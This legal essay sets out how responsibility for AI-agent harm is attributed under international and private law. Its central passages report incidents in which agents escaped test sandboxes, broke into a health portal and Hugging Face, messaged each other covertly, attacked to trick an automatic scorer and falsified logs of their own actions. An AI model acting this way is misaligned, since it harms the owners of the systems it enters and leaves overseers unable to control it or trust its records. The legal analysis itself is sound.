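# Legal Responsibility of States and Firms for Harm Done by Autonomous AI Systems

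## The legal questions raised when an AI system causes harm nobody intended

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies and governments use such systems to write software, answer customers and test computer security. Sometimes a system commits an unintended act, one that its operator neither ordered nor wanted. If that act harms somebody, the victim cannot sue the system. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, explains in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a human being, a company or a public body, or on nobody.

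One invented case shows how much depends on who ran the system. Engineers in a country called State A give an AI agent a timed test in code-breaking and tell it to score as well as it can. The test should run on an isolated machine, but someone has left a connection to the internet open. More computing power means a better score. The agent finds the connection, breaks into the network of a hospital in State B and puts the hospital's servers to work on its puzzles. The servers crash. For two days doctors cannot open patient records, surgeons postpone operations, and one patient gets treatment too late and suffers a lasting injury. Nobody in State A told the agent to touch a hospital. (The case is not far-fetched: Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported that models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and into other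 organisations.)

If State A's cyber-security agency ran the test, its conduct counts as the state's own because the agency is part of the state, and State B can raise the matter directly with State A.

Suppose instead that a contractor ran the test for the agency. A contractor is not normally part of the government, so State B has more to prove, for instance that the contractor was following the agency's instructions or working under its direction or control. The hospital might also sue the contractor.

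Now suppose a private firm ran the test to improve a product. The firm's conduct is not automatically State A's conduct, and the hospital's obvious route is to sue the firm. State A is the firm's home state, meaning the state under whose jurisdiction the firm develops or runs the system. State B may still have a different complaint against State A, which is that it failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from harming other states.

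The agent does exactly the same thing in all three versions.

### Two bodies of law

International law binds states, and claims under it are usually between states. In the hospital case, State B would bring the claim, not the hospital. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published the standard statement of the rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Lawyers call these the ILC Articles and generally regard them, with a few exceptions, as customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty.

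Under the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. Those obligations come from treaties and custom, not from the Articles, so State B must identify a particular rule that State A broke before it can rely on the Articles. Article 3 prevents State A from using its own law as a defence, even if its parliament had passed a statute allowing tests on live networks.

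Private law governs victims' claims against firms. National courts decide these claims, and the rules differ from country to country. For English law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* In his account, civil liability comes broadly from two sources. People take on some responsibilities voluntarily, mainly by contract, and the law imposes other liability on them, mainly through tort, the law of civil wrongs. The hospital in State B has no contract with the firm in State A, so its claim has to be in tort.

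### Technical, legal and moral attribution

Security engineers, lawyers and philosophers use "attribution" to mean different things. Technical attribution is finding out from evidence which system acted and who ran it. Legal attribution is applying a rule of law to treat conduct as that of a particular state or firm. Moral attribution is deciding who deserves the blame.

Establishing one of these does not establish the others. Even if server logs proved beyond doubt that the private firm's agent crashed the hospital's servers, that would not make the crash an act of State A. The International Law Commission says that attribution to a state rests on criteria in international law and not on a mere link of factual causation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in private dealings between companies. Current technical protocols can establish that an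 agent exists and that it had permission, in the computing sense, to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

A state must show who ran an AI agent before it can argue that another state is legally responsible for the harm. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, in a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, required a claimant to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

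Moral blame can differ from both. A firm might have to pay for harm it took every care to avoid, while the engineer who left the connection open pays nothing.

### What a claimant has to prove

Article 2 of the ILC Articles has two elements. There is an internationally wrongful act of a state when conduct, whether an action or an omission,

1. is attributable to the state under international law, and
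2. breaches an international obligation of that state.

These two elements make up the whole general test, which requires neither damage nor an intention to harm, although a particular obligation may require either. If State A's own agency ran the test, State B can establish the first element fairly easily, subject to a difficulty about human conduct discussed below, and the dispute moves to the second. If a private firm ran it, State B cannot establish the first element for the break-in itself and must base its claim on something that State A's officials did or failed to do. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the seizure of an embassy by private individuals. The state where the embassy is located is not responsible, as such, for the seizure, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building.

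In the usual private claim, the hospital would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm breached that duty by falling below the standard of reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind for which courts award damages. In English law, it would have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which includes showing that the servers would not have crashed but for the open connection (the "but for" test). The harm must also have been a reasonably foreseeable result of the firm's conduct.

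Those four elements describe negligence, and other standards of liability drop or change some of them.

| Standard | Meaning | Everyday example | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care | A driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist | The hospital must prove carelessness, such as leaving the connection open |
| Strict liability | Liability for causing harm, with or without reasonable care; some defences may remain | A dog bites a visitor, and in some legal systems the owner pays however carefully she kept it | Where such a rule applied, the firm could not escape by proving that it took care |
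| Absolute liability | The Space Liability Convention's term for its no-fault rule, which allows very few defences | A piece of a satellite falls through a roof, and the state that launched it pays | The Convention covers space objects, not AI systems |
| Vicarious liability | Liability for a wrong that someone else commits | A delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian on her round, and her employer pays | The hospital must find an employee who did wrong |

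Vicarious liability differs from the other standards in that it determines whose wrongs the defendant must pay for, rather than how much the defendant's care matters. Whittaker reports that English law does not allow an AI agent to be treated as the firm's employee for this purpose, because only a legal person can commit the wrong for which an employer answers. The firm can still be vicariously liable for the engineer.

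*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that every legal system that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, like cars and pets. When an object does harm, the normal practice is to trace the effects back to a person. If there is no such link, the event is an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss.

Absolute liability falls outside the ILC Articles, which deal only with wrongful acts. States can agree that one of them will pay for harm from an activity that breaks no rule, but they have to create that obligation separately.

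### Why unintended acts are hard for both

Both bodies of law developed around human conduct. Under the commentary to Article 2, an "act of the State" "must involve some action or omission by a human ...". In the version where State A's agency ran the test, officials launched the agent and left a connection open, but no official broke into a hospital. State B would argue that launching the agent was the state's act and the break-in was its result. State A would argue that its officials did nothing to the hospital at all. State B's argument seems stronger, since people did launch the agent, but the commentary dates from 2001 and does not deal with machines that choose their own steps.

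International law can hold a state responsible for harm it did not intend. Some obligations depend on intent; genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Where an obligation has no mental element, the International Law Commission treats the state's act as decisive, regardless of intention. Ignorance does not always excuse a state either. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

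In private law, the main difficulty is foreseeability. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that has passed an enormous number of tests and was designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them. One day it injures an infant while cleaning, and no one can find out why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner without a child making a mess. The makers say they could not have foreseen the injury.

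English negligence law weakens that defence, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact way the harm happens need not be. If a robot shares a floor with an infant, for example, it is enough to foresee that the robot might hurt the infant somehow. Blycha and colleagues take the same view of AI agents. They add that, because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, a deployer (the firm or public body that puts a model to work) ought to know that such harm is possible. The firm in the hospital case would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

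But the claim can still fail at breach. If the robot's makers took all reasonable precautions, they were not negligent, and the infant's family may recover nothing in negligence even though the harm was foreseeable. This seems to be the more serious problem for victims, because it grows as firms become more careful. The hospital could easily prove breach if the agent had an open internet connection, but it would find this much harder if the test environment met every standard and the agent found a flaw in it that no expert knew about.

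Rules that require a guilty state of mind are also hard to apply. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself, not the AI system, knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, and might be unable to prove either.

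### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), turned these difficulties into a general argument. He holds that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. Somebody always has control of an ordinary machine. The operator is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because it changes its own rules of behaviour and makes mistakes as part of learning. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic,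 or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The usual reply is that people chose to build and run the system. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's legal statement, said that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", the Law Gazette reported. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

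As a claim about law, Matthias's argument is too broad. He says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, but his premise about control is a moral one. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they could not control, because strict liability does not depend on control. He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers, which is close to Lavy's point.

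But the reply does not cover every case. Lavy himself acknowledged that harm can follow even when deploying the system was reasonable, and noted that Britain's strict liability statute for products does not cover pure software, which is what the agent in the hospital case is. A gap of that size is not necessarily a defect, since, as the Law Commission observes, plenty of the harm people do to each other also leaves nobody liable.

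### The order of the questions

A lawyer advising the hospital or State B would first look for evidence of what the agent did and who was running it. The next question is whether the act counts as State A's own and, if it does, which obligation State A broke. If a private firm acted alone, the question is whether State A did enough to prevent the harm. The last question is whether states should pay for such harm even without a breach, as they do for damage from falling satellites.

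The lawyer must then determine whether the agent's act counts as the firm's, whether the hospital can prove the firm was at fault, and whether the firm is liable even if the hospital cannot. A legislator must also decide what liability rule would make the next firm check the connection before starting the test.

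## Establishing what the system did and who ran it

In the hypothetical hospital case, everyone knew from the start whose agent had crashed the servers. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, the victims learned later, from OpenAI, that it had been running the agents. One of them also first learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent researched public spending on health. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it then turned to a statistics website belonging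 to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, where it gained access and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. (Scientific American introduced Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* with a line about access to "health care records", which goes further than the evidence.)

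OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing a vast number of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency looked at the email until the following afternoon, and the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI said it had been checking the facts and finding out what information the model had accessed.

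### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a published test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models, running as agents, got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. Most of this happened between 11 and 13 July. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

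Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI later disclosed that some agents had also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

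OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June | Mainly 11–13 July |
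| Operator links it to its own agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Victim learns of the intrusion | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 16 July, from its own monitoring |
| Public learns whose agents they were | 23 September | 21 July |

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers had similar incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by one of its models during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

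METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, as well as break-ins.

### Why Hugging Face could not name the model

Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out the sequence of the attack, the credentials involved and which activity was a decoy. It still could not tell whether the model behind the attack was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. The likely defendants would be very different in each case.

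A victim's logs record what happened on its own machines. OpenAI had the launch command, the instructions and the model's written reasoning, and the agents had worked partly through public services and other people's accounts. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

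Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. He was right, but such a suspicion would hardly amount to the "reasonable certainty" that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal required. OpenAI confirmed his suspicion on 21 July. If it had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible. Cameron points out that a victim may have to notify clients, insurers and regulators before it knows whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

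### What METR's review found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

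The review's findings support OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, and then joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

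In July OpenAI said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. The review by Wijk and colleagues found instead that the models could already generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. A lawyer who relied on OpenAI's first statement would have pleaded the wrong reason for the attack, though this would probably not matter to Hugging Face's claim, since the intrusion and the damage are the same on either account.

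Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised a command or its output. All the falsifications they saw were small, and Greenblatt describes them as tests that were easy to notice, so the transcripts remain useful evidence. A court would still want to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not access, including the victim's.

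The review has limits as evidence. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

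A bigger problem for a claimant is that, according to Greenblatt, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Someone suing OpenAI for negligence would need evidence on the first two above all. The review therefore helps a good deal with technical attribution but much less with establishing fault.

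### The facts that a claim needs

A lawyer can sort the evidence by the fact it proves. The evidence in the table includes the agent identifier, a label that ties an agent's actions to the account that launched it.

| Fact | What it helps to decide | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained, configured and launched the system | Whom to claim against, and whether a state body, a contractor or a private firm acted | Launch and account records, agent identifiers, contracts | Developer, deployer, cloud provider, any government customer |
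| What its instructions were | Whether the act was unintended, and whether a state directed it | Prompts, test plans | Deployer, any government customer |
| Which safeguards were off, and who decided that | Whether the operator took reasonable care | Test plans, settings, approvals | Developer, deployer |
| What earlier warnings existed | Whether the harm was foreseeable to the firm, or to the home state if the warnings reached it | Earlier incident reports, monitoring alerts, published research | Developer, deployer, regulators |
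| When the operator knew | Whether it could have stopped the harm or warned the victim sooner | Alerts, internal messages, notices to victims | Developer, deployer |
| What the system did | Whether it caused the harm | Agent transcripts, logs from both sides | Operator and victim |
| Where the harm fell, and how much | Which states and courts are involved, and the amount of damages | Forensic reports, repair bills | Victim |

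The victim controls only the evidence in the last row and half of that in the row before it. How much this matters depends on the legal rule. To prove negligence, the hospital would need the evidence on safeguards and warnings, which is mostly in the firm's files. Under strict liability, it could largely do without that evidence, but it would still have to show whose agent crashed the servers.

Investigators should carefully examine the instructions a system was given, because the same act can be intended in one test and unintended in another. Cameron describes a test in which Anthropic placed an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in a closed environment and told it to try to escape, which it did. It then gained wider internet access and posted messages on public channels, which nobody had asked for. An investigator who did not know about the instruction might think the escape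 was unintended, while one who knew only about the instruction might assume that Anthropic had also ordered what followed. The public cannot check the instructions in the Hugging Face case because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI's 37-page technical report left out the prompt that its researchers had given the agents.

The history of warnings is better documented, because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the first sign came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed internal software, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed days before the attack.

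A claimant would say that OpenAI had known since May. OpenAI would answer that nobody in charge of the July response had all the information. That argument may have some force under a rule that requires actual knowledge, but it is weak under negligence, where a court can ask whether a careful firm would have passed on the May observation.

### How fact-finding fails

The most obvious obstacle is that the operator controls the records. Courts can order a defendant to produce documents, but the claimant usually has to identify a defendant first. Records can also disappear before anyone asks for them. When OpenAI rebuilt the crashed software in early July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. It later reconstructed some entries from as early as 12 May. Even so, a lawyer's first letter to an operator should ask it to preserve transcripts, settings and a copy of the model.

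In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may be unable to get direct proof of events in territory that another state exclusively controls, so it allowed the victim state to rely more freely on inference. State B could ask for similar treatment if State A's agency held the logs. This would be harder to argue if a private firm held them, because State A might not have the evidence either.

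Late notice also delays the victim's own investigation. Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it. During that time Services Australia had no reason to save its server logs or look for the weakness that had let the agent in.

One incident can also involve several firms. In the Hugging Face case, Cameron counts three organisations with a part in the boundary that failed: OpenAI ran the test environment, an outside vendor supplied software with an unknown flaw, and Hugging Face controlled the systems that the agents entered. The four other services on which the agents used accounts could be added, as could the outside researchers who wrote ExploitGym. The researchers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, which seems to have pushed agents towards cheating. Each organisation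 has different records, and a defendant can use gaps in its own as a reason to blame the others.

### Duties to report incidents

Much of the record on Hugging Face exists because OpenAI chose to publish it. The technology newsletter Platformer stresses that OpenAI was not obliged to publish so much detail.

Some laws require reports to governments. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover that model, though the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

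California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither of OpenAI's two incidents did. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Under both laws the report goes to a public authority, so a victim still depends on the authority or the developer to pass the information on.

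Australia is considering a broader reporting duty. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's notice "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents, to be reported by set deadlines. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) expects new laws from 2027, possibly including mandatory reporting of breaches.

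According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies go beyond notification by tracking such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would have enough access to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would help them investigate questions that can't be settled from a short notice, such as whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

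The Medicare dates show roughly what a notification deadline could achieve. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and had been required to notify the victim within 15 days, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A three-day deadline would have saved almost four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI had the records of the breach but had not yet found it in them. To shorten that period, a legislator would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

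## Deciding whether the act counts as the act of a state

If State B can prove from the logs who launched the agent that crashed the hospital's servers, it must then connect that operator to State A under one of the attribution rules in the ILC Articles. A lawyer would normally check whether the operator was an organ of the state (Article 4), whether it exercised governmental authority (Article 5), whether the state instructed, directed or controlled it (Article 8), and whether the state adopted the act afterwards (Article 11). Article 7 covers officials who disobey orders or exceed their authority. Meeting one of these rules is enough for attribution, but State B must also show that the act broke one of State A's international obligations.

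### State organs

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission drafted the rule to cover organs of every kind and rank, in central or regional government, including anybody who has the status of an organ under the state's own law. State A's cyber-security agency plainly qualifies. The engineer who left the connection open was acting for State A just as much as the director who approved the test. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the same rule to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces when they use AI in combat.

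The International Law Commission notes that the same conduct can be attributed to several states at once. If State A's agency had run the test jointly with an ally's agency, State B might have a claim against both states.

A state cannot avoid responsibility under Article 4 by calling one of its organs a company. Samuli Haataja's chapter on attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) explains that a body can be an organ in fact if it acts in complete dependence on the state. A shell company that State A founded, staffed and paid, and that made no decisions of its own, might meet that standard, but an ordinary contractor with other customers would not.

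### Private bodies with public powers

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise some governmental authority. Their conduct counts as the state's only when they act in that capacity. Haataja repeats the International Law Commission's examples of airlines with immigration powers and security firms that run prisons. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. It does not matter who owns the company or how much public money it receives.

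For cyber operations, Haataja relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding expert guide to how international law applies to them. One of its examples is a private company that a state's law authorises to carry out a cyber attack on another state.

The contractor in the hospital case probably falls outside Article 5, because measuring how well a model breaks codes looks like an ordinary service that a government might buy. State B would have a better argument if a statute had given the contractor the job of defending government networks and the agent had got loose during that work.

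### Officials who disobey

If the director of State A's agency had forbidden any connection to the internet and the engineer had ignored the order, the disobedience would not prevent attribution to State A. Under Article 7, what an organ or an Article 5 body does in its official capacity remains the state's conduct even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

Haataja illustrates the rule with the *Caire* case of 1929. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Because the soldiers had worn uniforms and used the barracks, they appeared to be acting for the state, and Mexico was responsible for the killing even if they had acted against orders.

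The rule also applies to private bodies with public powers. In another *Tallinn Manual* example, a state gives a company legal authority to protect government networks by passive means only. The company exceeds that authority by hacking back at an attacker. The hack still counts as the state's act because it was incidental to defending the networks.

Purely private acts fall outside Article 7. If the engineer had used the agency's agent at night to mine cryptocurrency on the hospital's servers and kept the money, State A would have a good argument that this was private crime. But State B might find it hard to tell from outside whether the act was private or official. Haataja points out that a cyber operation involves no uniform or barracks, although servers that investigators associate with a state body may give a similar appearance of authority. He thinks a victim that can trace an operation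 to a state can usually rely on that appearance. It then seems fair to expect State A to produce evidence of the engineer's private purpose, since it holds the records.

### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 applies to people with no public status. Their conduct counts as the state's if they in fact carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these three is enough, and the activity need not be governmental.

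Instructions are the easiest link to recognise, as when an army asks a software company to carry out a particular cyber operation in support of a military campaign. Lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, not just for the group's activities in general. James Crawford, who guided the ILC Articles to completion, thought that open-ended instructions can be enough and may cover acts incidental to the task.

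Control has caused more argument. The leading case is *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that the contras depended so heavily on the United States that everything they did was an American act. The court rejected this. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of help that the court found insufficient: financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting targets and planning an operation as a whole. These were insufficient because the contras could have committed their abuses without American control. The United States was still responsible for its own support for them.

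The resulting test, effective control, requires the state to control the specific operation in which the wrong happened. The court applied it again in *Bosnian Genocide*, where Bosnia and Herzegovina sought to hold Serbia responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces with money and equipment, but the court found that those forces were not completely dependent on Serbia and that Serbia had not controlled the killings. It therefore did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, although it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it.

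A rival test comes from *Tadić* (1999), a criminal case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges asked whether Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces. To have overall control of a group, a state must take part in planning and supervising the group's military operations, as well as finance and equip it, but it need not control each operation.

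The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose State A pays a group of hackers, helps plan their campaign and supervises it from a distance, but the group decides on its own to release an AI agent into a hospital's network. State B could probably establish overall control. To establish effective control, it would have to show that State A controlled the operation against the hospital.

The International Law Commission distinguished *Tadić* from *Nicaragua* because the tribunal in *Tadić* was trying an individual and deciding which rules of humanitarian law applied to the conflict rather than whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the International Court of Justice also declined to use overall control for attribution. Zigane nevertheless thinks overall control suits AI better. She argues that opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed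 a particular violation by an armed group.

This difficulty seems to come more from secretive relations between states and armed groups than from AI. State B has to prove that State A controlled the people who ran the operation, but it does not have to prove that State A chose each step the software took. If State A tells a group to release an agent into a power grid, it has instructed that operation, however opaque the agent is. An adviser to State B should prepare to meet the effective control test, since the court has applied it in two major cases.

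How the test applies to the contractor in the hospital case might depend on the contract. In one possible contract, the agency pays $2 million for a report on the model's code-breaking ability and leaves the contractor to design the test. In another, it pays $200,000, but its officials write the test plan, supply the machines, decide which safeguards to turn off and can stop the test at any time. State B has a much better argument under the cheaper contract. Hannah Tonkin, whose work on private military companies Haataja cites, looks for the same kind of evidence: a detailed contract, a decisive state role in planning the operation, and state-supplied equipment.

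State A could still argue that it controlled only a test, not a break-in. When a private party goes beyond its instructions, the International Law Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct that was "really incidental to the mission", for which the state is responsible, from conduct that was clearly beyond it. The *Tallinn Manual* gives an example of each. If a company attacks another state's industrial systems on a government's behalf and the malware spreads to a third state, the damage there is attributable to the government. If the company instead uses malware it made for the government against a different country, contrary to its instructions, that attack is not attributable to the government.

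Haataja goes a little further. He imagines a company that follows a state's instructions to release an autonomous program against a uranium plant. The program behaves unexpectedly and also disrupts a plant in another country. He considers the extra damage incidental to the mission, because the company was trying to carry it out and had set the program's limits badly.

State B could use this reasoning. The contractor launched the agent to run the agency's test, and the agent broke into the hospital to score better on that test. However, the state in Haataja's example had ordered an attack, and the program merely hit one extra plant. State A ordered a test on an isolated machine, and a court could reasonably decide that breaking into a hospital went clearly beyond that order. This is probably the hardest version of the hospital case to predict.

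### Suppliers and licence holders

The case of the private firm that ran the test to improve its own product is much easier. Suppose State A's ministries account for 70% of the firm's sales. The firm might collapse without them, but in *Nicaragua* even a group's general dependence on a state, together with the state's support, was not enough to attribute its acts to the state. A customer who buys a finished product usually doesn't know about the supplier's internal tests, let alone control them. On the published record, OpenAI ran the evaluations that led to the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions for its own purposes, so neither intrusion looks like an act of the United States.

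A licence from State A would not normally make the firm's act an act of the state, because permission to do something is not an instruction to do it. A licence to develop AI models also does not give the firm public powers under Article 5, just as a licence to run trains does not make selling tickets an act of the state.

The *Tallinn Manual* treats the ability to stop an operation as part of effective control, so State B might point out that a regulator can order the firm to switch off a model. But the manual also calls for the state to determine how the specific operation runs, and a regulator normally leaves that to the firm.

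A government contract matters more if it goes beyond an ordinary sale. If a ministry asks the firm to break into a particular network, the firm acts on State A's instructions. If the ministry buys the model and its own staff run it, the ministry is the deployer, and Article 4 covers its use of the model. Neither arrangement would make the firm's unrelated product tests acts of State A.

State A may still have failed in its separate duty to prevent harm by private firms. Space law is stricter because the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for private activities in space. No comparable treaty covers AI.

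### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct can also become a state's own after it has happened, to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. In the best-known example, militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. Iran's leaders approved the seizure and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

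If State A's foreign minister apologised for the private firm's agent and offered to pay for new servers, she would be acknowledging the break-in without adopting it. But if the agent had also obtained passwords to the hospital's network, and State A's intelligence service told the firm to keep the access open so that the service could read the files, State A would have adopted the continuing intrusion. The crash on the first day might still be the firm's act alone, because State A adopted only the access.

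### Systems that depart from their task

Legal scholars, most of whom write about weapons, disagree about whether the ILC Articles' focus on human conduct causes a problem for attribution when a machine carries out the harmful act.

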